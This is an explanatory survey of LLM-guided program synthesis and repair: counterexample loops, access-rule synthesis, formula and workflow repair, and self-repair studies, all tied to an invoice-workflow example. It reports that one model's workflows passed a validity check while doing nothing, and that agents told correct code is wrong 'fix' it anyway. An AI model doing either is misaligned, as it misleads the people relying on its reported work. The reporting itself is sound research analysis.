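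Drafts can be useful even when they are wrong. None of GPT-4o's drafts solved any of the tensor tasks, but the search they guided solved 96% of them. The drafts also supplied unusual constants, which users of the earlier tensor tool had to type in themselves. Drafts could likewise supply the 5,000 in the invoice language, where an amount can be any whole number.

With ten drafts instead of 100, HYSYNTH's results differed by at most two tasks on the puzzles and tensors, but it solved nine fewer text tasks. A stricter version excluded every rule that did not occur in the drafts. It did worse than the normal version in every domain, and worse than unguided search on puzzles and tensors, because the drafts had left out rules that the solutions needed.

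### Taking account of where a step belongs

HYSYNTH's counts don't record where in a program a rule occurs. All four invoice drafts file the invoice last, but `file_document` costs 2 in every position, including the first. Narcissus, the system by Hinnerichs and colleagues, keeps the drafts as syntax trees and looks at the position that the search is about to fill. If c drafts have the same rules on the path from the root of the tree to that position, and s of those drafts continue with rule R, then R gets the score

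s / c

For the first step of the workflow, c is 4 and no draft files the invoice, so `file_document` scores 0. Three drafts have a third step and all three file the invoice there, so `file_document` scores 1 for that step.

Narcissus adds two more scores. One favours fragments that several drafts share, such as `request_approval(accountant); file_document()`, which occurs in three drafts in the example. The search can insert a shared fragment as a single unit. The other score favours programs of about the same size as the drafts and includes a constant that lets the search use any rule, even one that appears in no draft.

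Hinnerichs and colleagues compared Narcissus with searches guided by rule counts from the same drafts. On 100 ARC puzzles, in a language with 320 rules, Narcissus solved 40, while the searches guided by rule counts solved 10 or 12, depending on the search method. The drafts that followed the grammar solved 13, and an unguided search solved 4.

Drafts can also mislead a search. On 587 tasks that manipulate bits, where the drafts were poor, searches guided by rule counts solved at most 102 tasks, while an unguided search solved 302 and Narcissus solved 350. The researchers note that HYSYNTH avoids this problem by drawing about 100 drafts per task, enough to include most of the grammar. When they used 100 drafts per task from GPT-4o and a bottom-up search on 70 text tasks, Narcissus solved 49 and the search guided by rule counts solved 48. Context mattered more for speed than for the total there,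 since Narcissus needed only about a tenth as many programs.

Sending failed drafts back to the model did not replace the search. After three rounds of feedback with its errors or wrong outputs, the model had solved only three more text tasks.

### Keeping part of a program that failed

In self-reflection, a model sees its wrong program and the error, then writes the whole program again. Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis*, keep part of the failed program and give the model an easier task instead. In their example, a program has to turn "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" into "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU". The model's program left the city in. Their system has four strategies for such a failure:

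- *ForwardAll* keeps the whole program and asks for a second one that turns its output into the right answer, here by removing the city.
- *Forward1* keeps only the first operation, which splits the address at the commas, and asks for a program that gets from the pieces to the answer.
- *Backward1* keeps only the last operation, which joins two texts with a comma. The model then writes one program to find the street and another to find the postcode.
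- *IfThenElse* is for programs that are right on some of the examples. It keeps the program for those, asks for another that handles the rest, and asks for a condition to choose between them.

In the two forward strategies, software runs the part it has kept, and the results become the inputs of the new task. Working backwards is harder because many pairs of texts can produce the same output. The model proposes a pair, and software checks that joining the two texts gives the right output. For Excel formulas, this produced usable subtasks in only 485 of 1,089 cases.

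Khan and colleagues started from 327 text transformations and split the examples for each into a set to learn from and a set to test on, in 18 different ways. They removed every case that the model solved on its first try or within four rounds of self-reflection. The first three strategies together solved 210 of the remaining 665 Python cases (31.6%). ForwardAll solved the most, 115, but each strategy solved some cases that the others did not. In Excel, the three solved 223 of 1,134 cases (19.7%). IfThenElse solved 25 of the 221 Python cases in which the first program was partly right.

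The comparison somewhat favours the new strategies. It included only cases where self-reflection had already failed, so any further attempt could only add successes. Khan and colleagues did not give self-reflection the same number of extra calls, some of which might have succeeded by luck. The subtasks clearly fix many failures, but it is not known how many of these a few more ordinary attempts would also have fixed.

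In the original invoice task, with only the manager's approval, IfThenElse could start from a draft that forgets the limit:

```
on_invoice(request_approval(manager); file_document())
```

This is right for the 6,200-euro invoice but wrong for the 4,000-euro one. The system would look for a condition that is true of the first and false of the second. Many limits meet that requirement, so the finished workflow could pass both examples and still use the wrong limit.

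### The counterexample loop

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, finds the missing examples automatically. It needs a specification that covers every input. For the invoice rule, that is the version in logic, under which nothing happens to invoices of 5,000 euros or less. The loop has four steps:

1. The synthesizer proposes a program that is right on all the examples collected so far.
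2. The verifier searches for an input on which the program breaks the specification.
3. If no such input exists, the program is correct for every input and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the verifier returns the input as a counterexample, the synthesizer adds it to the examples, and the loop goes back to step 1.

Replacing a failed candidate in this way is called refinement. The table shows one possible run, which starts with no examples. The synthesizer always proposes the smallest program that fits, with the lowest limit that fits. The programs in the table go inside `on_invoice`.

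| Round | Proposed steps | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `file_document()` | 4,000 euros: files the invoice instead of doing nothing |
| 2 | `if_amount_over(4000, file_document())` | 6,200 euros, manager agrees: files without asking |
| 3 | `if_amount_over(4000, request_approval(manager); file_document())` | 4,500 euros: asks the manager instead of doing nothing |
| 4 | the same with a limit of 4,500 | 5,000 euros: asks the manager instead of doing nothing |
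| 5 | the same with a limit of 5,000 | none |

The verifier can check the program without trying every amount. In round 4 it can treat the amount as an unknown a and use a logic solver to find a value over 4,500 but not over 5,000. In round 5 the solver proves that the program and the specification agree for every amount, whereas ordinary tests could cover only the amounts that somebody thought of.

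Each counterexample also separates programs that gave the same outputs on the earlier examples. Once 4,500 euros is among the examples, a bottom-up search can no longer treat limits of 4,000 and 5,000 as equivalent, so it has to bring back programs it had discarded.

The choice of counterexamples can greatly affect how many the loop needs. If the verifier had returned 4,001 euros in round 3, then 4,002 and so on, the loop would have needed 1,000 counterexamples to raise the limit to 5,000. Two well-chosen invoices, of 5,000 and 5,001 euros, are enough to rule out every other limit. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, give a lower bound for finite sets of candidate programs. In general, the loop needs at least as many counterexamples as the smallest number of examples that can single out any program in the set.

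*Decision Tree Learning in CEGIS-Based Termination Analysis* (2021) describes how the validator adds an example after each failure so that the same counterexample can never come up twice. The synthesizer must fit all the stored examples, so every round rules out at least one candidate. If the set of candidates is finite, the loop must end, either by finding a correct program or by showing that the set contains none. Jha and Seshia point out that the loop is not guaranteed to end if the set is infinite. The invoice language is infinite because amounts have no upper bound, although raising the limit step by step would still reach 5,000.

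### When a language model makes the proposals

A language model can replace the synthesizer in the loop. The guarantee on accepted programs still holds, because the verifier checks a program the same way regardless of what wrote it. But the model's next program isn't guaranteed to handle the earlier counterexamples. The model might correct the limit after round 4 but drop the approval step in the same answer, which would bring back the fault from round 2.

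Software can run each proposal on the stored counterexamples and reject repeated faults with little computation, but it can't make the model propose something new. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main difference from the classical loop. Egolf and colleagues ran a loop without any feedback and found that their model often wrote the same wrong solution many times, even at a temperature of 0.8. Such a loop needs a limit on attempts. When it reaches the limit, the user learns only that the model failed, because the model may never have tried the correct program.

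AutoCedar writes access rules in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in an application. Its specification consists of floors, which are requests that the rules must allow, and ceilings, which limit what they may allow. If a candidate breaks a ceiling, the software prompts the model to tighten the rules and gives it a request that they wrongly allow. If a candidate breaks a floor, the software prompts the model to loosen them. To demonstrate this, the researchers took a correct set of rules for a music-sharing app and deleted the rule that protects unreleased tracks under embargo. The verifier returned a case in which the album's producer downloads such a track.

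Both models the researchers tested produced verified rules for all 221 benchmark tasks within the limit of 20 attempts. GPT-5.5 needed 1.67 attempts on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 2.51. On a set of 100 tasks from the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 85 in a single attempt without seeing the formal target. Most of the improvement came from adding a loop with the verifier's plain output, which raised the total to 94. GPT-5.5 solved all 100 when the software also gave the direction of the fix and warned the model about repeated candidates.

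In a separate test, AutoCedar had to work out the floors and ceilings from written requirements. Of the 197 sets of rules that passed verification, 19 were wrong, all because the floors or ceilings were wrong.

*LimICE* (2026) reports that keeping too many counterexamples can over-constrain the search for a loop invariant and even make the search fail. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a program goes round a loop, and verifiers need such statements for their proofs. LimICE builds an invariant in parts and filters the counterexamples after each part. When the language model fails to find a part, a symbolic learner takes over.

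*Large Language Model Enabled Program Synthesis* (Li, 2025) uses a symbolic search to propose programs and calls a language model during the search. The search puts its counterexamples and most promising partial programs into a prompt, and the model returns fragments that might help. These fragments change the probabilities in the grammar, which changes the order in which the search tries programs. If the model repeats a mistake, the search takes longer but can continue without the model.

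### Counterexamples instead of scores

Many systems give the model only a score for its program, such as the number of tests passed. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) tried giving it counterexamples instead in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. In planning, a computer looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. A heuristic is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The simplest way to use one is hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and stops if there is none.

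The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write heuristics with which hill climbing never gets stuck. Formally, every non-goal state reachable from the start through moves that lower the heuristic's estimate must also have such a move. A checker explores these moves on a set of training tasks. It stops at the first non-goal state without one and returns that state, its estimate and the estimates of the states that follow it.

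In one blocks task, two blocks had to change places and each was in the other's way. The model's first heuristic gave the starting state an estimate of 4, but lifting either block raised the estimate to 5, so hill climbing could not begin. The final version detected that the blocks were in each other's way and added 2, so the starting state had an estimate of 6 and lifting a block lowered it to 5.

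Across ten kinds of planning task, the loop needed 3.4 heuristics on average. The best earlier method has the model write 25 and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. Because the checker stops at the first failure, checking took about 11 minutes per kind of task, compared with the 206 processor-hours reported for the earlier method. The new heuristics solved 623 of 900 test tasks by hill climbing alone, while the earlier method solved 573 with a search that can back up and try other routes.

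The researchers also ran their loop with different feedback, giving the model the training task it had failed and the number of states the search had explored. The resulting heuristics solved only 412 tasks by hill climbing. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of counterexamples, because the goal also changed to finding heuristics that solve more tasks with the more forgiving search.

Acceptance is also a weaker guarantee here than in AutoCedar, because the checker covers only the training tasks and passes a heuristic on a task if it finds no counterexample within 30 seconds. Still, the property carried over well to the test tasks, most of which were much larger. Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs, and the other failures were timeouts.

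### Turning a model's reasoning into a solver

All of these systems call a model again for each new kind of task, and most do so for every task. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) instead use a model to write the synthesizer itself. They collected about 100 records of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoning through tasks, including its failures. A coding agent, which is a model that writes, runs and corrects code on its own, then read the records and wrote an ordinary Python solver that makes no model calls.

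In one set of tasks, the program must be a series of text replacements that turns every example input into its output. Each replacement swaps up to three characters for up to three others. Even with a series of five, a typical task has about 10³³ possible programs, and checking a billion a second would take around 10¹⁷ years. The solvers avoid this by comparing inputs with outputs to find plausible replacements, so they test only hundreds or thousands of programs.

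The table shows the results on 1,216 hard tasks, with series of up to 20 replacements. The costs are based on public prices and include building the solvers.

| Method | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, up to 32 tries per task | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Qwen coding agent working on each task | 24.9% | about $224 |
| One solver written by the Qwen agent | 74.7% | $0.85 |
| Seven solvers together | 84.7% | $7.11 |
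| Seven solvers, then gpt-oss-120b if they fail | 85.8% | $19.89 |

The second and third rows use the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was far better at writing a search procedure once than at carrying out the search 1,216 times. The combination in the last row used 78% fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120b alone. On easier tasks, with at most five replacements, gpt-oss-120b solved 93.8% and the seven solvers 91.3%, so the benefit there was mainly in token use.

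Because a finished solver is ordinary code, it behaves almost identically each time. When Naik and colleagues reran solvers on the hard tasks, the outcome changed on fewer than 1% of them. The inconsistency instead arises when the agent builds the solver. In three attempts with the same 100 records, the Qwen agent built solvers that used different algorithms and solved 52%, 59% and 75% of the hard tasks. Users can at least compare such solvers on known tasks before putting one to use. The reasoning in the records also mattered, since a solver built from records without it solved only 25%.

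The solvers also tend to write longer programs than necessary, since a task counts as solved once the program reproduces all its examples. Naik and colleagues tested them on real data from historical linguistics, where the replacements represent how a language's sounds changed over time. The best combination of solvers reproduced 80% of the sets of examples, but only about 30% when the rules had to be compact. Many of the longer programs handled examples individually instead of finding the general sound change. Similarly, an invoice workflow with a separate condition for every example invoice would reproduce all its examples but could process the next invoice incorrectly.

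## How is a faulty program repaired without being rewritten?

When a test shows that a program is wrong, a system can discard it and look for another, as the counterexample loop does. This is wasteful if nearly all of the program is right. If an invoice workflow has a limit of 500 euros instead of 5,000, only one of the seven nodes in its syntax tree is wrong. A repair tool can replace that node, leave the other six unchanged, and rerun the validator.

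If the office asks a language model to rewrite the workflow, the model generates every token again, so any of the six good nodes can change. If the model gets each of those nodes right 98% of the time, independently, it will damage at least one in about 11% of attempts (1 − 0.98⁶).

A model can damage correct work when someone tells it the work is wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites experiments in six domains, including coding, in which agents did this. This may be because assistants tend to accept the premise of a request, so a model asked to find a fault may "fix" code that has none.

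Limiting an edit to one part of a program helps only if that part contains the fault. A repair tool therefore has to locate the fault, generate possible edits and choose between them.

### Formulas that are almost right

Bavishi, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Repair for Low-Code Formula Languages*, studied broken formulas in Excel and in Power Fx, the language of Microsoft's app-building tool Power Apps. Most were almost correct. The names and values were usually present and in the right order, and the errors were mostly in punctuation, such as a missing bracket. The researchers call fixing such formulas the last-mile repair problem. Given a broken formula s, the task is to find a formula r that meets three conditions:

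r ∈ L(G),  C(r) is true,  dist(s, r) ≤ δ

L(G) is the set of formulas that the grammar G allows. C stands for rules that a grammar can't express, for example that every function exists. The distance is the edit distance in tokens, and δ is the largest distance allowed. If several formulas meet the conditions, the best is the one a person would be most likely to write.

Their system, LaMirage, builds a repair tool for a language from its grammar and a set of rules. The developer also marks some tokens as unreliable, meaning that users often misplace them or leave them out. These are mostly brackets, commas and other punctuation. LaMirage repairs a formula as follows:

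1. A parser reads the formula from left to right. Along the way, the rules correct faults that new punctuation can't fix, such as the misspelling `IsBlnk` for `IsBlank`.
2. When the parser can't continue, it goes back past the last few reliable tokens. A setting from one to four determines how many.
3. From there, LaMirage inserts and deletes unreliable tokens in every way that the grammar and the distance limit allow. It keeps the reliable tokens in their original order.
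4. The parser continues from each version, starting with the one that has the fewest edits.
5. LaMirage ranks the finished formulas by number of edits. A small language model, CodeBERT, breaks ties by estimating how natural the punctuation looks.

The rules can also expose a fault before the grammar does. One user wrote `If(!IsBlank(LunchSeminar, UpdateContext(...` in Power Fx. The grammar allows a comma there, but `IsBlank` takes only one argument, so LaMirage inserted a closing bracket before the comma.

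Sometimes the fault is too far back for step 2. The Excel formula `=IF(COUNT(B1:C1<2,0,1)` lacks a bracket after `C1`. Because `COUNT` accepts any number of arguments, Excel reads the 0 and the 1 as two more of them and reports an error only at the end. For such cases, LaMirage has a second neural network, trained on deliberately broken formulas to predict where the fault is. LaMirage uses it only if going back from the reported error produces no repair. A wrong prediction can waste time, but it can't produce an invalid formula, because the symbolic search still generates the edits.

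### One missing bracket in the invoice workflow

Suppose someone edits the invoice workflow by hand and loses a bracket:

```
on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, request_approval(manager); file_document())
```

The parser reaches the end of the line while `on_invoice(` is still open. If names and numbers are reliable and the setting is two, it goes back to the point just after `manager`. One extra bracket is enough to make the line valid, but it can go in two places:

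```
on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, request_approval(manager); file_document()))
on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, request_approval(manager)); file_document())
```

The first repair files only invoices over 5,000 euros, while the second files smaller ones too. Both are valid and one edit away, so the language model has to choose between them, and it will choose whichever looks more like the workflows it was trained on. In this case, the tool should show the office both versions and ask which one it wants. Neither repair can change the limit or the manager, because the search can't edit them.

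If the bracket after `manager` were missing instead, only one single-edit repair would exist, and the tool could make it without asking.

### LaMirage against its rivals

Bavishi and colleagues tested LaMirage on 200 broken formulas in each language. The formulas came from help forums, except for half of the Power Fx set, which came from anonymised usage data. The table shows how often each system's first suggestion matched the correct formula. The tool grmtools is purely symbolic. BiFi is a neural network that the researchers trained on formulas, and Codex-Edit is a version of OpenAI's Codex for editing existing text.

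| System | Excel | Power Fx |
|---|---|---|
| Excel's built-in correction | 83 | – |
| grmtools | 97 | 98 |
| Codex | 111 | 86 |
| BiFi | 115 | 34 |
| Codex-Edit | 147 | 106 |
| LaMirage | 174 | 170 |

The researchers had about 268,000 correct Excel formulas for training but only 29,000 in Power Fx, and all the neural systems did worse on Power Fx. LaMirage's score fell by only four formulas, probably because its grammar and rules made up for the shortage of training data. LaMirage took a median of 32 milliseconds per Excel formula, compared with 5.8 seconds for Codex-Edit, although the second figure includes network time.

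Codex-Edit sometimes changed more than it should. The formula `=LEN(MID(A2,1,SEARCH("<",A2))` needed one closing bracket. Codex-Edit added it but also inserted `-1`, which changes the result. Excel accepts the new formula without an error, so a user might never notice.

To see which parts of LaMirage mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. Without the domain-specific rules, LaMirage repaired 138 Excel formulas and 153 Power Fx formulas. Removing CodeBERT made no difference in Excel, where ties were rare, but led to 19 fewer repairs in Power Fx. Removing the network that predicts fault locations led to 7 fewer repairs in Excel and 11 fewer in Power Fx. Changes to the search reduced repairs more. When LaMirage could edit everything before the reported error, instead of only the last few tokens, it often ran out of time and repaired 71 formulas in Excel and 116 in Power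 Fx. When Codex replaced the symbolic search in choosing punctuation, LaMirage repaired 128 formulas in Excel and 112 in Power Fx.

The test formulas were probably easier than real ones in one respect, because the researchers left out any formula whose correct version they could not be certain of. That would exclude cases like the invoice line with two possible repairs.

### Repair without a grammar

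In the same year, some of the same researchers built RING, an alternative that needs no grammar or hand-written rules. *Repair Is Nearly Generation* (Joshi, Cambronero and colleagues, 2022) describes how RING gives Codex the broken program, the compiler's error message, and examples of repaired programs that had similar errors. Codex writes several complete corrected programs, and RING ranks them by the average log-probability of their tokens. The method works for any language with error messages and some examples, and the researchers tried it on six.

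In Power Fx, RING's first suggestion was right for 71% of the formulas, compared with 85% for LaMirage. One of RING's first three suggestions was right for 85%, so it ranked the correct repair second or third for 14% of the formulas. In Excel, RING's first suggestion was right for 82% of the formulas, compared with 71% for LaMirage.

However, Joshi and colleagues had added 73 formulas with type errors, such as text where Excel needs a number, to the original set of 200. LaMirage had repaired 174 of the original formulas, and its 71% on the enlarged set is about 194 repairs. If its results on the original formulas stayed the same, it repaired only about 20 of the new ones. The rules that Bavishi and colleagues list for their Excel tests don't include type repairs, so RING's lead may come largely from errors that nobody had written rules for.

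RING had the opposite weakness on PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, where it repaired only 10% of the commands on its first try. The researchers attribute this to Codex presumably having seen little PowerShell in training. A company's private workflow language would have the same problem. Codex is long out of date, and a current model would probably do much better in all six languages, but RING's method still can't guarantee that the repaired program is valid or that the edit changes only the faulty part.

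### Patching a whole workflow

A workflow can contain dozens of steps with settings that refer to each other, so repairing one takes more than fixing brackets. The IBM product that Wrenn and colleagues studied in August 2026, Concert Workflows, repairs the output of a language model before the user sees it. It builds workflows from blocks, each of which performs one action in another system, such as taking a backup of a server. The first version worked like this:

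1. A model restates the request in technical terms, then searches for suitable blocks and similar existing workflows.
2. The model writes a step-by-step plan.
3. It writes the whole workflow as JSON.
4. The Fact-checker, which is ordinary code, compares the workflow with the definitions of the real blocks and links each error to a line.
5. The model receives the errors and writes a patch, which lists only the changes to make.
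6. The Fact-checker checks the patched workflow. By default, the system allows two rounds of patching.

Wrenn and colleagues chose patches because patching is quicker than rewriting and less likely to disturb correct parts. If the invoice workflow called `request_signature`, a patch could change that name to `request_approval` and leave the limit unchanged.

Patches fixed simple slips but struggled with deeper faults, such as malformed steps inside loops or wrongly declared variables, which can affect every step that uses them. The second version, which produced far more valid workflows, builds them in stages, starting with the variables, then the main steps, then the steps inside loops and conditions. It also tries simple fixes in ordinary code before asking the model for a patch.

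The second version produces a higher share of valid workflows, but besides adding patches, it plans earlier and gives the model more documentation. The study has no comparison without patches, so the increase isn't evidence that patching itself helps.

The table shows the second version's results on 29 real requests, each run eight times. The third column is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgment of whether valid workflows did what the user had asked.

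| Model | Valid | Met the request | Cost per workflow | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.8% | 6.9% | $0.016 | 66 s |
| Mistral Medium | 96.1% | 44.8% | $0.197 | 47 s |
| Mistral Small | 95.7% | 34.5% | $0.010 | 43 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 55.2% | $0.024 | 34 s |
| Granite 4 Small | 84.1% | 17.2% | $0.008 | 52 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1% | 34.5% | $0.079 | 151 s |

The model that produced the most valid workflows was the worst at fulfilling requests. Its workflows often contained only a comment saying that the necessary actions were unavailable. Such a workflow has no invalid lines, so the Fact-checker reports no errors and the model gets no chance to repair it. The judge's verdicts are only a rough guide, because the researchers have not yet compared them with those of human experts. IBM does have people review the workflows before running them.

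### Five retries for a gain of six points

*Chat2Workflow*, published in April 2026, measures validity and usefulness separately. Its pass rate is the share of workflows that are well formed, load into the workflow platform Dify and are consistent with the request's variables and main steps. Its resolve rate is the share of 237 test cases in which the workflow runs and gives a satisfactory result. Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores, with a pass rate of 80.2% and a resolve rate of 60.2%.

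The researchers then gave two other models a repair loop. After each failed check, the system could try again, up to five times, and special modules repaired the four most common faults:

- stray formatting marks around the JSON
- JSON that software can't read
- steps in an impossible order
- a mismatch between the workflow and the list of steps that the model had announced beforehand

The resolve rate rose by 4.78 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 6.05 points for GPT-5.2. The system also gave the models extra guidelines and summaries of the variables from earlier versions of the workflow, which may account for part of the gain.

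The gain is small partly because these modules repair the workflow's form. Correcting the announced list of steps, for example, doesn't change what the workflow does. If the office's workflow had the wrong limit, none of the four modules would detect it.

But form alone doesn't explain the result. Without the loop, GPT-5.2 had a pass rate of 67.5% and a resolve rate of 47.4%, so its valid workflows resolved roughly 70% of their test cases. If the loop had made every invalid workflow valid, and these had worked as well as the others, the resolve rate would have risen by about 23 points. The actual gain was about a quarter of that, so either many workflows stayed invalid or the repaired ones were worse than average. The second explanation is plausible because a request that leads a model to write broken JSON is probably hard, and the model may also have misunderstood it.

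### Tracing a symptom to an earlier step

Suppose the office adds a step in which a language model reads the amount from a scanned invoice. The model reads "6.200,00", the European way of writing 6,200, as 6.2. The condition works correctly, but 6.2 is not over 5,000, so the filing step doesn't run. Weeks later, someone looks for the invoice in the archive and can't find it. The error is in the reading step, although the filing step seems to be at fault.

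Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, present FlowFixer, a system for finding and repairing such faults. It works on agentic workflows, in which some steps call a language model while the workflow runs. FlowFixer converts the record of a failed run into a standard list of steps with their inputs, outputs and settings. A language model then writes assertions, which are conditions that each step should satisfy, in a small formal language. They come in three kinds:

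- Existence: the step has everything it needs and produces an output, as in `assert node.output != None`.
- Order: the step runs after the steps it depends on. In the invoice workflow, approval must come before filing.
- Cause: the output agrees with the request and with earlier steps. For instance, the amount must equal the sum of the lines on the invoice.

Software checks the assertions against the recorded run. In the invoice case, the reading step would fail the check on the sum, and the filing step might fail a check that the invoice is in the archive. FlowFixer gives each step a suspicion score, which is higher for steps that violate a larger share of assertions and for steps that come earlier, because an early error can cause later ones. The reading step should therefore rank first.

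FlowFixer next assigns the fault to one of 16 causes, such as a poor prompt or a missing input check. Each cause has a repair strategy that limits the edits the model may propose. Before running the repaired workflow, the system checks the workflow's structure, whether the edit fits the diagnosis, and whether the edit is too large or too small.

In one of the researchers' cases, a travel workflow planned a summer trip to Iceland but suggested activities unsuitable for summer and left out hotels. FlowFixer traced both faults to an early step, which had dropped the season and the hotels when it divided the request into subtasks, and replaced that step's prompt. In another case, long or badly formatted questions crashed a question-answering workflow. FlowFixer's first patch added a step to check the input but left the next step connected to the old one. The system rejected this patch without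 running it, and the second patch corrected the connection.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 recorded failures from Dify and two similar platforms. The best competing method repaired 59.4%, and SWE-agent, a well-known agent for fixing ordinary software, repaired 43.7%. FlowFixer identified the faulty step in 84.4% of cases and the right cause in 87.9% of those. It got both right in about 74% of all cases, which is close to its repair rate, so better diagnosis would probably lead to more repairs.

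When FlowFixer worked from the raw record instead of the symbolic version, its repair rate fell to 47.0%. It fell further, to 41.7%, without a store of feedback and lessons from earlier repairs. The symbolic version therefore matters a great deal but doesn't account for all of FlowFixer's advantage.

The quality of the assertions also depends on the model that writes them, which was GPT-5.2 in these tests. If the model writes an assertion that small invoices should be filed when the office doesn't want that, FlowFixer may make a correct workflow faulty. A repair counted as a success if the changed workflow ran successfully on the original test inputs, which is weaker evidence than a person's approval of the result.

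### Can models repair their own mistakes?

Most of these systems use a language model to write the edit, and some researchers doubt that models are good at correcting their own work. Much of the dispute is about what to compare repair with. Suppose a model solves a task in 40% of tries and can repair 30% of its failed programs. One round of repair would raise its success rate from 40% to 58%, but discarding the failed program and trying again, with the same 40% chance, would raise it to 64%.

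Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing faulty programs with writing new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models wrote Python programs, saw the test results, explained what was wrong and tried to fix it. Given the same number of programs, repair was often only slightly better than fresh tries, and sometimes worse. On one set of problems, GPT-4 did 5% better than with fresh tries alone when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and attempted ten repairs of each. More first drafts make it more likely that one is close to correct.

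GPT-4's repairs were limited by its explanations of the errors. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. When GPT-4 worked from these explanations instead of its own, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the people. The people sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

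Van der Vleuten's master's thesis, *Dr. Boot* (2023), found that training a small model on repairs improved its first attempts at a program, but that repairing programs at run time was probably no better than sampling the same number of new ones.

Recent results on repair depend on the size of the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did better, and used fewer tokens, when they started over than when they repaired a failed program. Giving the model details of the failed test helped no more than telling it only that the program was wrong. The proposed explanation is anchoring, in which having the failed program in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

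*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five fresh programs. Repair did at least as well for the three stronger models but worse for one with 8 billion parameters. It used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, points out that the comparison isn't quite fair because the repairs were generated at temperature zero and the fresh programs at 0.8.

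Many other positive results have no such comparison. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests for 32 especially hard problems, and all four improved substantially. But the baseline was a single attempt, so some of the improvement could have come from having more tries.

Repeated repair also stops helping quickly. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models made most of their successful fixes in the first two passes. After that, they kept returning to the same places and making similar changes, and most models did worse with more reasoning. GPT-5.3 Codex fixed the most problems. These results support a low retry limit like IBM's, although newer models may benefit from more passes.

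Researchers agree more about the value of outside feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) cites evidence that models can get worse at symbolic reasoning when they criticise their own answers without a sound checker. Tests that the model writes for itself are a poor substitute for such a checker. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the self-written tests of one well-known system. By contrast, *ReflexiCoder* (2026) trains a model to find and correct its errors without running the code or consulting another model. This could reduce the need for outside feedback when the model is in use, but an office that rents a model can't do the special training required.

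*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that models often can't locate an error but can correct it once someone shows them where it is. A parser or validator can supply that location for any error that breaks a rule. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that structural checks before a run caught mismatches between tools more consistently than free-form criticism did.

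The comparison with fresh tries also assumes that there are good tests to pick out the right program. With no tests, an office would have several different workflows and no way to choose between them. If the manager has already approved the current workflow, they would have to check a fresh version from the beginning, while a patch to the limit lets them concentrate on one number and the invoices it affects.

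## Can a model write an automation once and stay out of its execution?

Once an office has checked and approved its invoice workflow, it has little reason to ask a language model what to do each time an invoice arrives. In a compiled workflow, the model writes the procedure once, which then runs as ordinary code with few or no further model calls. Anyone can read in advance what will happen to an invoice, and each run costs almost nothing. But the office loses the model's ability to improvise when something unexpected happens.

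### How much to leave to the model

At one extreme, an agent calls a model to choose each step as it works. It looks up the amount, reads the result, asks the manager, reads the answer and files the invoice. At the other extreme, the finished `on_invoice(…)` program compares the amount with 5,000 and calls functions without a model. Between the two, code controls the order of the steps but calls a model at fixed points, for instance to read the amount on a scanned invoice.

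*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the middle design. Its example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. An agent that runs the loop itself may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line code loop visits every page exactly once and needs the model only for the writing. A stronger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but only code can guarantee that the loop runs eight times.

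The other argument for LLM-as-Code is that the model has less text to read. An agent normally rereads its whole history before each step, so a long task gets slower and more expensive as it goes on. In LLM-as-Code, a model call receives the full text of only the calls that led to it, plus a short summary of each finished branch. A call that handles the eighth page therefore doesn't receive the full text of the other seven.

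The researchers built an agent of this kind to operate a computer through its screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of the tasks in three areas of the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The best earlier system completed 80.4% with up to 100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone completed 72.1%. Both comparison scores come from a public leaderboard, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from moving the loop into code. Qi and colleagues accept that an agent may do better on open-ended work, such as research with no known stages.

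### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) has experts define the procedure as source code, called a blueprint. A model can help draft the blueprint, but during a run it handles only limited subtasks. The researchers tested this on travel planning, where one rule forbids repeating a restaurant within a trip. A simple agent broke the rule 156 times in 1,000 tasks, and ATLAS, a more elaborate system from Google, broke it 20 times. The blueprint never broke it, because its code removes already-used restaurants from the options before the model chooses the next one.

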